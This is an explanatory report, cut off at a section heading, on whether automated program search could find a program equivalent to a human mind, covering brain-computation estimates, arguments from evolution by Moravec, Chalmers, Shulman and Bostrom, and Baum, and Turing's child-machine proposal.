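# Could automated search find a program equivalent to a human mind?

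## What the claim says and what it assumes

In automated program search, a computer generates candidate programs, tests them and builds on the ones that do best, so nobody has to write the final program by hand. Some artificial intelligence researchers think that such a search, with enough computing power, could produce a human-equivalent program, meaning one that matches a human mind in every ability when run on adequate hardware. The program would not have to copy a particular person or work the way a brain does. The usual reason for optimism is that natural selection produced human minds without foresight.

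The proposal combines three claims, each stronger than the last: that a program equivalent to a human mind exists, that an automated search could find one if it ran for long enough, and that a search could find one in a useful time, meaning years or decades on computers people could actually build. Someone can accept that the program exists and still think the search is hopeless.

### Why such a program should exist

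The claim that a human-equivalent program exists (the existence premise) follows from two others. The first is that brains are physical systems, and physical events in a person's brain and body produce what she says and does in response to what she sees and hears. The second is that computers can simulate physical processes closely enough for most purposes, as they do with weather or the flow of air over a wing. So a program that simulated a brain in sufficient detail, and received the same inputs, ought to produce the same kind of behaviour.

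What counts as "closely enough" matters here. A simulated brain would diverge from the original within moments, much as a simulated storm diverges from the real one. But neurons are noisy, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, and a real brain would not repeat itself exactly either. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 suggestion to tolerate any deviation smaller than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next. The requirement for a human-equivalent program is looser still, since it only has to be as capable as a person.

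The premise also doesn't cover inner experience. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, without reference to consciousness. Under that definition, someone who believes that no program could feel anything can still accept the premise.

Some people reject this premise. The best-known is the physicist Roger Penrose, whose argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose held that human mathematicians can see the truth of such a statement for any system that supposedly captures their own reasoning, so no program can capture it. He inferred that the brain uses some physical process that computers cannot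 calculate. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had drawn a similar conclusion from Gödel in 1961. The common reply to Penrose is that the unprovable statement is true only if the system is consistent, and mathematicians, who make mistakes, cannot vouch for the consistency of their own reasoning. Nobody has shown that neurons depend on uncomputable physics, either. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human skill rests on bodily know-how that formal rules miss, but this is a stronger objection to hand-written rules than to calculating what neurons do. Carlsmith mentions the doubters, observes that most scientists assume the opposite, and does not pursue the question. If Penrose is right, there is no such program for a search to find. The rest of this report assumes that he is wrong.

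### How little existence proves

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass for a person in written conversation without doing anything that resembles thinking. The machine uses a table in which each row pairs one possible sequence of messages from the other person with a reply that a sensible person might give. It finds the row that matches the conversation so far and prints the reply. If the replies are good, no conversation short enough to fit the table would reveal that it is a machine. The table exists as a mathematical object, and so does the program that looks up replies in it.

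The table needs a row for each string the other party might type. If the other party types 1,000 characters, a bit under 200 words, using only the 26 letters and the space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10¹⁴³¹. Nearly all of them are gibberish. Claude Shannon's experiments of 1951 put the information in English text at roughly one bit per character, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely continuations each time, so about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the strings, or 10³⁰¹, read as English. The observable universe holds around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table with one row per atom would have enough rows for only about 266 characters of English, or about fifty words.

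Nobody could build this lookup table, because it would need an absurd abundance of memory. Carlsmith sets such tables aside for that reason. Nobody could find the table by search either, because the search would have to determine the entry in every row.

Small programs can be just as hard to find. A program of 1,000 bits is 125 bytes, about the length of a sentence, and there are again 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates of that length. A computer testing 10¹⁸ of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. So a human-equivalent program might fit on a phone and still be out of reach of a search that tries strings one after another.

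If a program equivalent to a human mind exists, it is almost trivially true that some search would find it given unlimited time. The search could go through all programs in order of length, giving each one longer and longer to run, until it reached the right one, though it would also have to recognise that program, which is a separate problem. People disagree about whether a search could find it in a useful time, which depends on how much better than blind trial a search can be.

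### What an automated search does

An automated search generates candidate programs, scores them and uses the scores to choose the next candidates, without a person designing each one. The search space is the set of all candidates it could try. The score, which some fields call a fitness function, measures how well a candidate does. People still have to choose the search space and how candidates are scored.

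The procedure is to propose programs, score them, select among them and repeat. In a toy example, the goal is a program that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 5 and 3 into 7, and the only candidates are formulas of the form *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. A formula's score is the sum of its three squared errors, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

| Round | Proposed formulas, with scores | Kept |
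|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3*x* (5), *x* + 1 (14) | 3*x* |
| 2 | 3*x* − 1 (2), 2*x* (3), 3*x* + 1 (14), 4*x* (35) | 3*x* − 1 and 2*x* |
| 3 | one-step changes to both, among them 2*x* + 1 (0) | 2*x* + 1 |

In the second and third rounds, the search takes each formula it kept and proposes every formula made by changing one of its two numbers by one. It reaches 2*x* + 1 although nobody wrote that formula down. It would have got stuck if it had kept only the best formula in the second round, 3*x* − 1, because every one-step change to that formula scores worse. Real searches have the same problem on a far larger scale.

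Four kinds of search matter here, and they differ mostly in how they propose candidate programs. Enumeration tries candidates in a fixed order and uses the score only to determine when to stop, so earlier results don't affect what it tries next. Evolutionary search makes random changes to the best candidates so far and often combines parts of two of them. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, computes which small change to each adjustable number in the program would improve the score, then makes all those changes at once. It works only where small changes to the numbers change the score smoothly. In search guided by language models, a model trained on large amounts of text and code takes earlier candidates and their scores as input and generates the next ones.

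Carlsmith counts trained neural networks as software, which may seem odd because no one wrote the knowledge in them as lines of code. He describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to make. On this view, most of today's AI already comes from automated search.

### How much hardware a mind would need

A program also needs a computer fast enough to run it, and estimates of the required speed use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The total number of FLOP measures how much work is done. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year.

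Finding a program can take far more computation than running it. According to figures Carlsmith cites, a well-known image classifier uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. The estimates below cover only the computing speed needed to run a program, not the total computation needed to find one.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve about ten times a second, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A vision program needed roughly 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion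 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which brings the estimate for the whole brain to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s, and gave $1,000 as the price at which it would make economic sense.

His hardware forecast was not far off. Carlsmith gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a graphics processor that sold for about $10,000 in 2020, which is ten times the forecast price, but at the start of the forecast decade (an instruction is not quite a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters at this level of precision). The retina is a weaker basis for his estimate. Biologists have since found that it does much more, such as anticipating motion and adapting to light. Scaling up neural networks that predict the retina's signals gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a whole brain. Carlsmith puts little weight on those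 figures, partly because the networks may be far bigger than necessary.

His preferred method counts signals crossing synapses, the junctions between neurons. Assuming one FLOP per crossing gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Assuming about 100 per crossing, to cover learning and any calculation in a neuron's branches, gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that a mind needs more than 10²¹ below 10%. The upper figure is based partly on the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. He acknowledges that converting erasures to FLOPs requires further assumptions.

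All these numbers concern what would be enough. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough to build one but leaves open whether a better design would need fewer.

Newer estimates have not changed the range much, but most of them build on earlier ones. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *GATE* starts from the same figure and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude to account for the brain's efficiency. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) relies on earlier reviews and takes 10¹⁶ from a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It warns that the number is a unit of comparison and does not imply that such a machine would reproduce a mind. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) is the outlier, with an estimate of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s from its own model of the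 brain and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ from a second method. Its first calculation assumes that neurons fire at their maximum possible rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues report typical resting rates of 0.5 to 4 times a second in human recordings, so the first result looks more like a ceiling than a best guess.

Zanichelli and colleagues decline to give a single number. They are concerned with emulation, which copies the brain's internal workings and is a stricter aim than a human-equivalent program. The number for emulation depends on how much biological detail turns out to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates, as Carlsmith reports them, range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

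Existing machines are fast enough for most of the plausible range. The supercomputer El Capitan reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 17 times the top of Carlsmith's preferred range. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of Colossus, xAI's AI training cluster, above 10²⁰ FLOP/s at lower numerical precision. Memory is a tighter constraint. At about one byte per synapse, a brain holds 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes. Storing that would take thousands of 2020 graphics processors, though El Capitan has enough memory, at 5.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Moving the data between chips fast enough is harder still. The hardware could still fall short if the true requirement is above 10²¹ FLOP/s, but most of the evidence suggests it is lower.

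Nobody has a program equivalent to a human mind. A team led by Lu has run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues class such work as a feasibility study, which shows that a network of that size can run, with little attempt to reproduce human behaviour. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a starker case. It has 302 neurons, biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, and a single modern graphics processor has more than enough speed and memory to simulate them. Models now reproduce particular behaviours of the worm, but according to Carlsmith, nobody had built one as of 2020 that behaved like the animal across a wide range of situations.

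Even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an enthusiast for hardware forecasts, agreed in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, his reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that enough computing power is necessary but not sufficient. He proposed to get the software by studying the brain region by region until its methods were understood well enough to copy. Automated search is a way to get the software without first understanding the brain.

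## The case for repeating evolution on computers

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced a human mind. It worked much like an automated search. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes supplied the candidates, and survival and reproduction scored them. Optimists argue that people could run the same process on computers and do better than nature, because they can choose what to select for.

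### Birds, aeroplanes and minds

Moravec made this argument as early as 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He compared artificial intelligence with powered flight, where "birds, bats and insects clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it". His general rule was that if something exists in nature, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly difficult. Evolution and technology both work by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining them, and both have limited time and materials.

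Moravec also explained how trial and error can produce anything complicated. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. A design with 100 two-way choices has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. But a designer who settles the choices in ten stages of ten has only 1,024 versions to try at each stage, or 10,240 in all, plus some effort to plan how the stages fit together. The result will probably be bulkier and less efficient than the best design. He thought evolution had worked this way, going from molecules to cells to organs to animals. The shortcut works only if half-finished designs can be scored. If every design scored zero until all 100 choices were right, the search would again need about 10³⁰ trials.

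The comparison with flight is weaker support for automated search than it seems, because people designed aeroplanes rather than evolving them. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel, where they could measure a wing's lift without building the rest of the aircraft. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* includes an imaginary sceptic who suspects that people will have to copy evolution by building a large population of flying machines and adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes, but engineers found a quicker way. Flight is a reason to think that people can build what nature has built, but it is little evidence that they should do it by running evolution again.

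Moravec believed the main obstacle was a shortage of computing power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputes this. According to the note, the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, while existing computers might achieve it with the right program. Artificial evolution is one possible reply, since it needs a great deal of computing power but few ideas about how minds work, though it still needs good ideas about how to search.

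The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument into premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human, judged by behaviour alone. His argument runs:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something such as a war, or a decision not to build it, gets in the way.

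Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, which is much more cautious than most enthusiasts' forecasts. He argues from evolution to AI on the grounds that people have foresight, which evolution lacked, and so should be able to get the same result much faster.

He notes that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had outside help, relied on processes that no machine can reproduce, went through a history too complicated to duplicate, or was enormously lucky. To address these objections, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the claim that evolution produced intelligence. This makes the argument clearer but doesn't refute the objections. Someone who thinks human intelligence took extraordinary luck will now deny that evolution produced it "nonmiraculously", instead of denying that people could repeat it. The change also doesn't address the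 objection about a complicated history, which could be entirely mechanical and still require too many resources to repeat.

Chalmers treats artificial evolution as one possible route to AI, alongside machine learning and copying the brain. He warns that researchers had made optimistic predictions about artificial evolution, as they had about other methods, and been disappointed.

### Two arguments in one

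Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that an appeal to evolution can support two different conclusions. One is that building a mind is not very hard, so engineers will probably find some way to do it. The other is that running evolution on fast computers would itself produce a mind.

They call the first of these the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
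2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms starts the same way but then relies on computing power:

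1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection that took place in nature.
4. So evolutionary algorithms will be able to produce human-level intelligence before long.

Both arguments need the premise that the task was not hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom take this to mean that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. If the task was hard, workable designs are rare and only an extraordinarily lucky planet produces such intelligence. Humans would find themselves on a successful planet in either case, which is an observation selection effect discussed in its own section below. If evolution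 was merely lucky, a search that repeated one planet's history would almost certainly fail, and we would need enough computing power to repeat the histories of a vast number of planets.

The argument from problem difficulty also depends on how skilled engineers are. Shulman and Bostrom observe that evidence of this skill has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, for instance from the record of AI research. They add that someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because she already expects engineers to solve problems that evolution could not. The argument is therefore most useful to people who think engineers are at least roughly as good as natural selection but doubt that they can do much better.

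The argument from evolutionary algorithms rests on a claim about computing power rather than this judgement about human skill. Literally rerunning evolution looks infeasible, since Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating all the nervous systems in evolution within a year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, far beyond any existing machine. The argument therefore depends on how much less computing power a designed search would need than a simulation of evolution.

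### Where a designed search could save

Most of evolution's history may be irrelevant to a search for a mind. Computers run on electricity, so the search does not have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. Much of all past selection may have gone into that chemistry. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single cells alive today, against about 10¹⁹ insects. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and on one view only their evolution matters for AI.

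Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used this point in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). As Shulman and Bostrom report his argument, Legg accepted that nobody could match evolution's full computational resources, but held that people could repeat its progress towards intelligence much faster and with far less computation, since the relevant part of the history is short. He also thought a search could score candidates on pure tests of intelligence, designed so that small improvements earn slightly better scores.

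Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, rather than testing for intelligence directly, and the benefits of intelligence often don't outweigh its drawbacks. A bigger brain needs more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against evolving parasites.

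Even useful mutations usually disappear, because their few early carriers die or fail to pass them on by bad luck. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a mutation giving its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. A computer could store every promising candidate and test it again. The search would still need many test runs to tell a 1% advantage from noise, but it would no longer lose small improvements by accident.

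In nature, the same lethal mutations also recur generation after generation, because nothing records that they are lethal. A program could keep a list of changes that never work and stop proposing them. It could also look for patterns in the failures, and try something else after a hundred similar changes had failed.

Evolution can also get stuck in dead ends, like the one in the earlier toy example. The human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. Moravec mentions that octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have the nerve connected at the back and no blind spot. No series of small, useful changes has rewired the vertebrate eye in hundreds of millions of years. A designer can help a search escape such dead ends by keeping a more varied population, accepting worse candidates for a while, or starting with easy tests and gradually making them harder.

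A designed search could also accept a mind that needs a building full of hardware, whereas evolution could keep only minds that an animal could carry and feed. Legg points out that a brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of his time used 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. Accepting larger designs fits well with Moravec's point that designs built in stages tend to be bulky. Shulman and Bostrom also find it plausible that a search could judge a candidate's competence with far less computation than its brain would perform over a natural lifetime.

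No one knows how much all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Their highest estimate of the computing power needed, before any savings, is 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Saving 25 orders of magnitude would reduce that to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about six times the speed of El Capitan, but saving only 5 would leave a hopelessly large 10³⁹ FLOP/s.

The larger savings are hard to get by cutting waste alone. If nine out of ten candidates in nature were useless, a search that avoided all of them would save one order of magnitude. Saving 25 orders this way would require all but one part in 10²⁵ of nature's search to have been wasted. A better method of choosing what to try next could save more, but the argument would then depend on how good that method is, and evolution's example is no evidence of that. Skipping the chemistry is not a further saving, because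 the estimate of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ already covers only nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed. They consider the argument from problem difficulty easier to support, though on intuitive grounds.

### Why evolution cannot have searched by brute force

All these savings assume that evolution was an inefficient search. The physicist Eric Baum argued in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?* that it must have been fairly efficient, because otherwise it would not have produced humans in the time available.

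Baum's argument starts with the number of creatures that have ever lived, which Shulman and Bostrom report he very roughly estimated at between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes a figure of 10³⁵ for those on the way to humans. If each creature tested one genome, even 10⁴⁰ trials would cover all possible programs only up to about 130 bits long. Baum estimates that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

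Evolution could have succeeded with any genome that produced an intelligent animal. But for brute force to find one, at least one in 10⁴⁰ of all possible 80-million-bit strings would have to be such a genome, which would mean that, in effect, only about 133 of the 80 million bits mattered. Running the same search on a trillion trillion other planets would extend the reach of brute force by only about 80 bits.

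Baum then considers a hypothetical search that finds the best program of *n* bits after looking at only *n*⁴ candidates. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10³¹ candidates, which is within the number of creatures that may have lived. The fourth power is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that such a method exists for programs in general. With at most 10⁴⁰ trials, the number of candidates could grow no faster than about the fifth power of the program's length.

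Palermo doubts that the comparison is exact. Baum's hypothetical search has a fixed target, but it is unclear what the best organism in evolution would be. By numbers, ants are doing much better than humans, with a population of about 10¹⁶. Palermo also notes that the task becomes easier if the program only has to be good. This affects how seriously to take the fourth power, but it does not make brute force more plausible.

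Evolution worked partly by improving existing animals step by step. A mutation changes one part of a creature that already works, so its effect on survival is evidence about how that part functions in its setting. Baum thinks this is a large advantage over trying whole genomes at random, but he doubts that it is the full explanation. He thinks evolution also got better at searching over time.

His main example is the set of genes that control how animal bodies develop. One of them, *ey*, amounts to an instruction to build an eye at a given place, and the Hox genes help determine which body part grows where. Once animals had such genes, a mutation could change when or where an instruction applied, often producing a recognisable variation such as longer legs or a larger brain. Evolution could then search among combinations of working parts, whereas random changes to single letters of DNA mostly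 do nothing useful.

Sex is another example, because it lets a population combine useful mutations that arose in different animals. The physicist David MacKay calculated the effect in a simple model where every gene contributes separately to fitness. Selection adds about one bit of information to the genome per generation without sex, but with sex it can add up to roughly the square root of the genome's length in bits, or about 9,000 bits per generation for Baum's figure of 80 million bits. Real genes interact, so the true advantage is probably different. Baum also suggests that introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes, help sexual reproduction swap useful blocks without cutting them in half, but this was controversial when he wrote.

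Richard Watson, a computer scientist at Southampton, has since argued that evolution can learn from past experience, according to the University of Southampton's *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016). According to the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), the regulatory connections between genes change under selection in the same way that connections in a neural network change during training. For example, an animal with one longer leg would limp, but if its genes are connected so that all four legs grow together, a single mutation can lengthen them all and make it faster. If Watson is right, evolution already uses some similarities between mutations, and a designed search would gain less from using them than Shulman and Bostrom suppose.

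### What a designed search would have to supply

If Baum is right, the search needs more than mutation and selection. It also needs a way of writing programs in which small changes often produce sensible variations, as changes to an animal's developmental genes do. It may also need to improve that way of writing programs while it runs. Baum argues that backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the changes for gradient descent, can't make this kind of improvement. It adjusts the numbers in a network but can't change how the network learns, so it could never have discovered something like sex.

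Programmers can easily provide some of this by hand. Since the 1970s, they have built an equivalent of sexual reproduction into evolutionary algorithms by combining parts of two candidates. They also write programs from reusable functions, which work a little like the *ey* gene. But nobody knows which reusable parts a mind needs. Biologists can read the genome, which contains the solution that evolved in animals, but it consists of instructions for how cells grow, so programmers can't simply run it as a program that thinks.

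If people cannot supply the right parts, the search will have to discover them, which could undo some of the savings. Sex and introns are probably older than nervous systems, since plants and fungi also have them, so a search that starts with the first neurons leaves out the period in which they arose. Hox genes belong to animals, but Baum stresses that evolution ran for billions of years before it arrived at them. A designed search does not have to invent metabolism, because computers have electricity, but it would have to invent a good genetic language unless somebody writes one.

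## The case for searching for a program that learns

A direct search for an adult mind would have to find everything that mind had learned over decades. It may be easier to search for a much shorter program that starts out knowing little and learns the rest, as a child does. Such a program would need to be able to learn French or the rules of chess, but it would not need to contain them at the start.

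### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing suggested both the search and the program that learns. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he described a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. He thought the success of this search in nature gave some support to the view that intellectual activity consists mainly of search.

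In 1950 Turing estimated the work of writing a program by hand to simulate an adult mind. He guessed that a machine could hold its own in a written conversation with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes), which he put at half the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years.

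Turing's arithmetic is right. Sixty people writing 1,000 digits a day for fifty years, without a day off, would produce 1.095 billion digits. But he assumed that they would never have to discard any work, and his estimate was for a program that could hold a conversation, which is only part of what a mind can do.

Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped this would make it easy to program. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing likened the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this to be faster than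 evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

The other half of the work was education, which Turing assumed would take about as much effort as bringing up a human child. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He also noticed that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments receives very little information, at most one bit from each. At Shannon's rate of one bit per character, learning a forty-line poem this way would take more than a thousand rewards and punishments. Turing therefore wanted to give the machine instructions in some language as well.

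### How long the innate program could be

The human genome gives a rough ceiling on how much a child machine needs to contain. It has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each pair has four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. This is about six times Turing's guess for the adult.

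The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections among 86 billion neurons. It takes about 36 bits to say which neuron a connection leads to, so a full list would need 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than half a million times what the genome holds. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates a gap of five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex alone, and concludes that the genome specifies rules for wiring instead of individual connections. A rule as simple as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify every connection in a grid of any size.

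Learning does not necessarily supply all the missing bits. Repetition and chance could account for many of them, since a rule that wires neurons partly at random produces a network with a very long description but no more knowledge than the rule contained.

The brain's share of the genome is probably much smaller than 800 megabytes, though nobody has measured it. Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8% of human DNA, which would leave about 66 megabytes for the entire body. Kurzweil has claimed that the genome compresses to about 50 megabytes, half of them for the brain. Baum's figure mentioned earlier for the program in DNA is 10 megabytes.

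The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's calculation in 2010. He argued that the genome contains instructions for making proteins, not a design for the brain, and that a brain results only when those proteins interact inside cells, and the cells interact with one another and with their surroundings. Similarly, a one-line program can draw a detailed map if it calls a large mapping library, so its length is a poor guide to how much code the job requires.

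The machinery in a human egg cell comes largely from genes in the genome, and a mouse's egg has much the same machinery, so it can't hold much information specific to human minds. Physics and chemistry are harder to dismiss, because they fold proteins and move molecules around without DNA specifying how. A computer would have to simulate all that, which would take a great deal of computation, or use different rules that achieve the same result, and those rules could be longer. The genome's size is therefore decent evidence that the innate part of a mind has a short description that cells can carry out, but weaker evidence that it would be short as a computer program. *Complex computation from developmental priors* describes the unpacking of a genome into working circuits as a mystery, and adds that artificial evolution has yet to discover powerful network designs systematically in the same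 way.

### How much of a mind is innate

Turing's notebook comparison also assumes that most of what matters is acquired after birth. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that this is wrong for most animals. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a pup raised by foster parents of the other species still digs its own species' burrow. Natural selection favours such innate abilities because an animal that needs a month to become competent may die before then.

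Humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, but Zador thinks they too rely on innate structure. He points out that one program for answering questions about images trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. To get through as many in a year, a child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night. He infers that children start with brains organised for what they will need to learn.

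If he is right, the program to search for is more like a half-written notebook than a blank one. The genome would still limit its size, but several megabytes of specific, useful structure are harder to find than one simple learning rule.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small artificial genome could hold this kind of structure. They trained a network with about 600,000 connection strengths to recognise handwritten digits. The genome was a second network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, trained to generate those strengths from labels attached to the neurons. The large network it generated got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, against 98% for a fully trained one. On a harder set of colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training.

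So a short description can encode a good deal of skill, but it did not produce a better learner. On the photographs, networks with a compressed genome started ahead but learned at the usual rate, and a genome made for digits slightly slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothes. The genomes also came from networks that had already learned the task, so the experiment is stronger evidence that such genomes exist than of how to find them from scratch.

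### A search inside a search

Looking for a program that learns involves two searches, one inside the other. The outer search proposes a learning program. That program runs the inner search, changing itself in response to experience until it performs as well as it can. The outer search scores the result and proposes another. In animals, evolution is the outer search and learning during a lifetime is the inner one.

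Each trial takes a long time because a program that learns must do its learning before anyone can judge it. *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (Skaba, 2018) describes a project to give a small humanoid robot human-level intelligence, and considers searching for a core program that would build a mind from experience. Skaba writes that each candidate might need about three years in the world before it could be judged, however fast the core ran. If a search needed 10,000 generations, each building on the last, it would take 30,000 years, no matter how many robots took part in each generation. He chose to write the core by hand and let the robot program the rest.

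A simulated world could run faster than the real one, but testing many candidates would still take a lot of computation. Running a brain for three years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 10²³ FLOP. El Capitan could do that in roughly 15 hours if a single candidate could use its full speed, so a million candidates would take about 1,700 years. Ajeya Cotra's AI forecasts, discussed under the time estimates, use both the size of the genome and the computation in one human lifetime as starting points.

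The search might take far less computation if short tests could identify good learners early, or if the outer search needed far fewer candidates than evolution did. People might also write the learning program themselves and leave only the inner search to the computer, which is how they built most of modern AI.

### How gradient descent finds its way

Most of today's inner searches use gradient descent, which the earlier toy problem can illustrate. The aim was to find a formula *ax* + *b* that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 3, 5 and 7, scored by the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the search starts from 3*x*, so *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.

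1. Run the formula on the examples. It gives 3, 6 and 9.
2. Compare these with the right answers. They are too high by 0, 1 and 2, so the score is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5.
3. Calculate how fast the score would change with each number. For *a*, this is twice the sum of each error times its input, 2 × (0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3) = 16. For *b*, it is twice the sum of the errors, 2 × (0 + 1 + 2) = 6.
4. Both results are positive, so raising either number would make the score worse. Lower each by a small fraction of its result, say one hundredth. Now *a* is 2.84, *b* is −0.06, and the score has dropped to about 2.56.
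5. Repeat. After about 700 rounds, both numbers are within 0.01 of the right answer, 2*x* + 1.

Gradient descent can change both numbers at once by any amount, so it doesn't get stuck at 3*x* − 1, as the earlier search could.

A neural network may have billions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Backpropagation carries out the third step for all of them. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each number contributed.

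The slopes give gradient descent a large advantage over a search that uses only scores. To find the same slopes from scores alone, a search would have to change one number slightly, run the network again, record the difference, and repeat this for every other number. For a network with a billion numbers, that means a billion extra runs. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with about as much computation as two extra runs. Changing all billion numbers at once in a random direction typically achieves only about 1/30,000 of the improvement that a step of the same size along the slope would bring.

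Turing's pupil received one reward or punishment at a time, and natural selection similarly depends, in effect, only on how many offspring survive. A search that follows gradients could need far less computation than evolution used for the same progress. But the billion slopes all come from the same few examples, so they are not a billion separate facts, and they describe only the effects of small changes to the current network. They don't show whether a program would work better with a different kind of memory.

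### What the search found in language models

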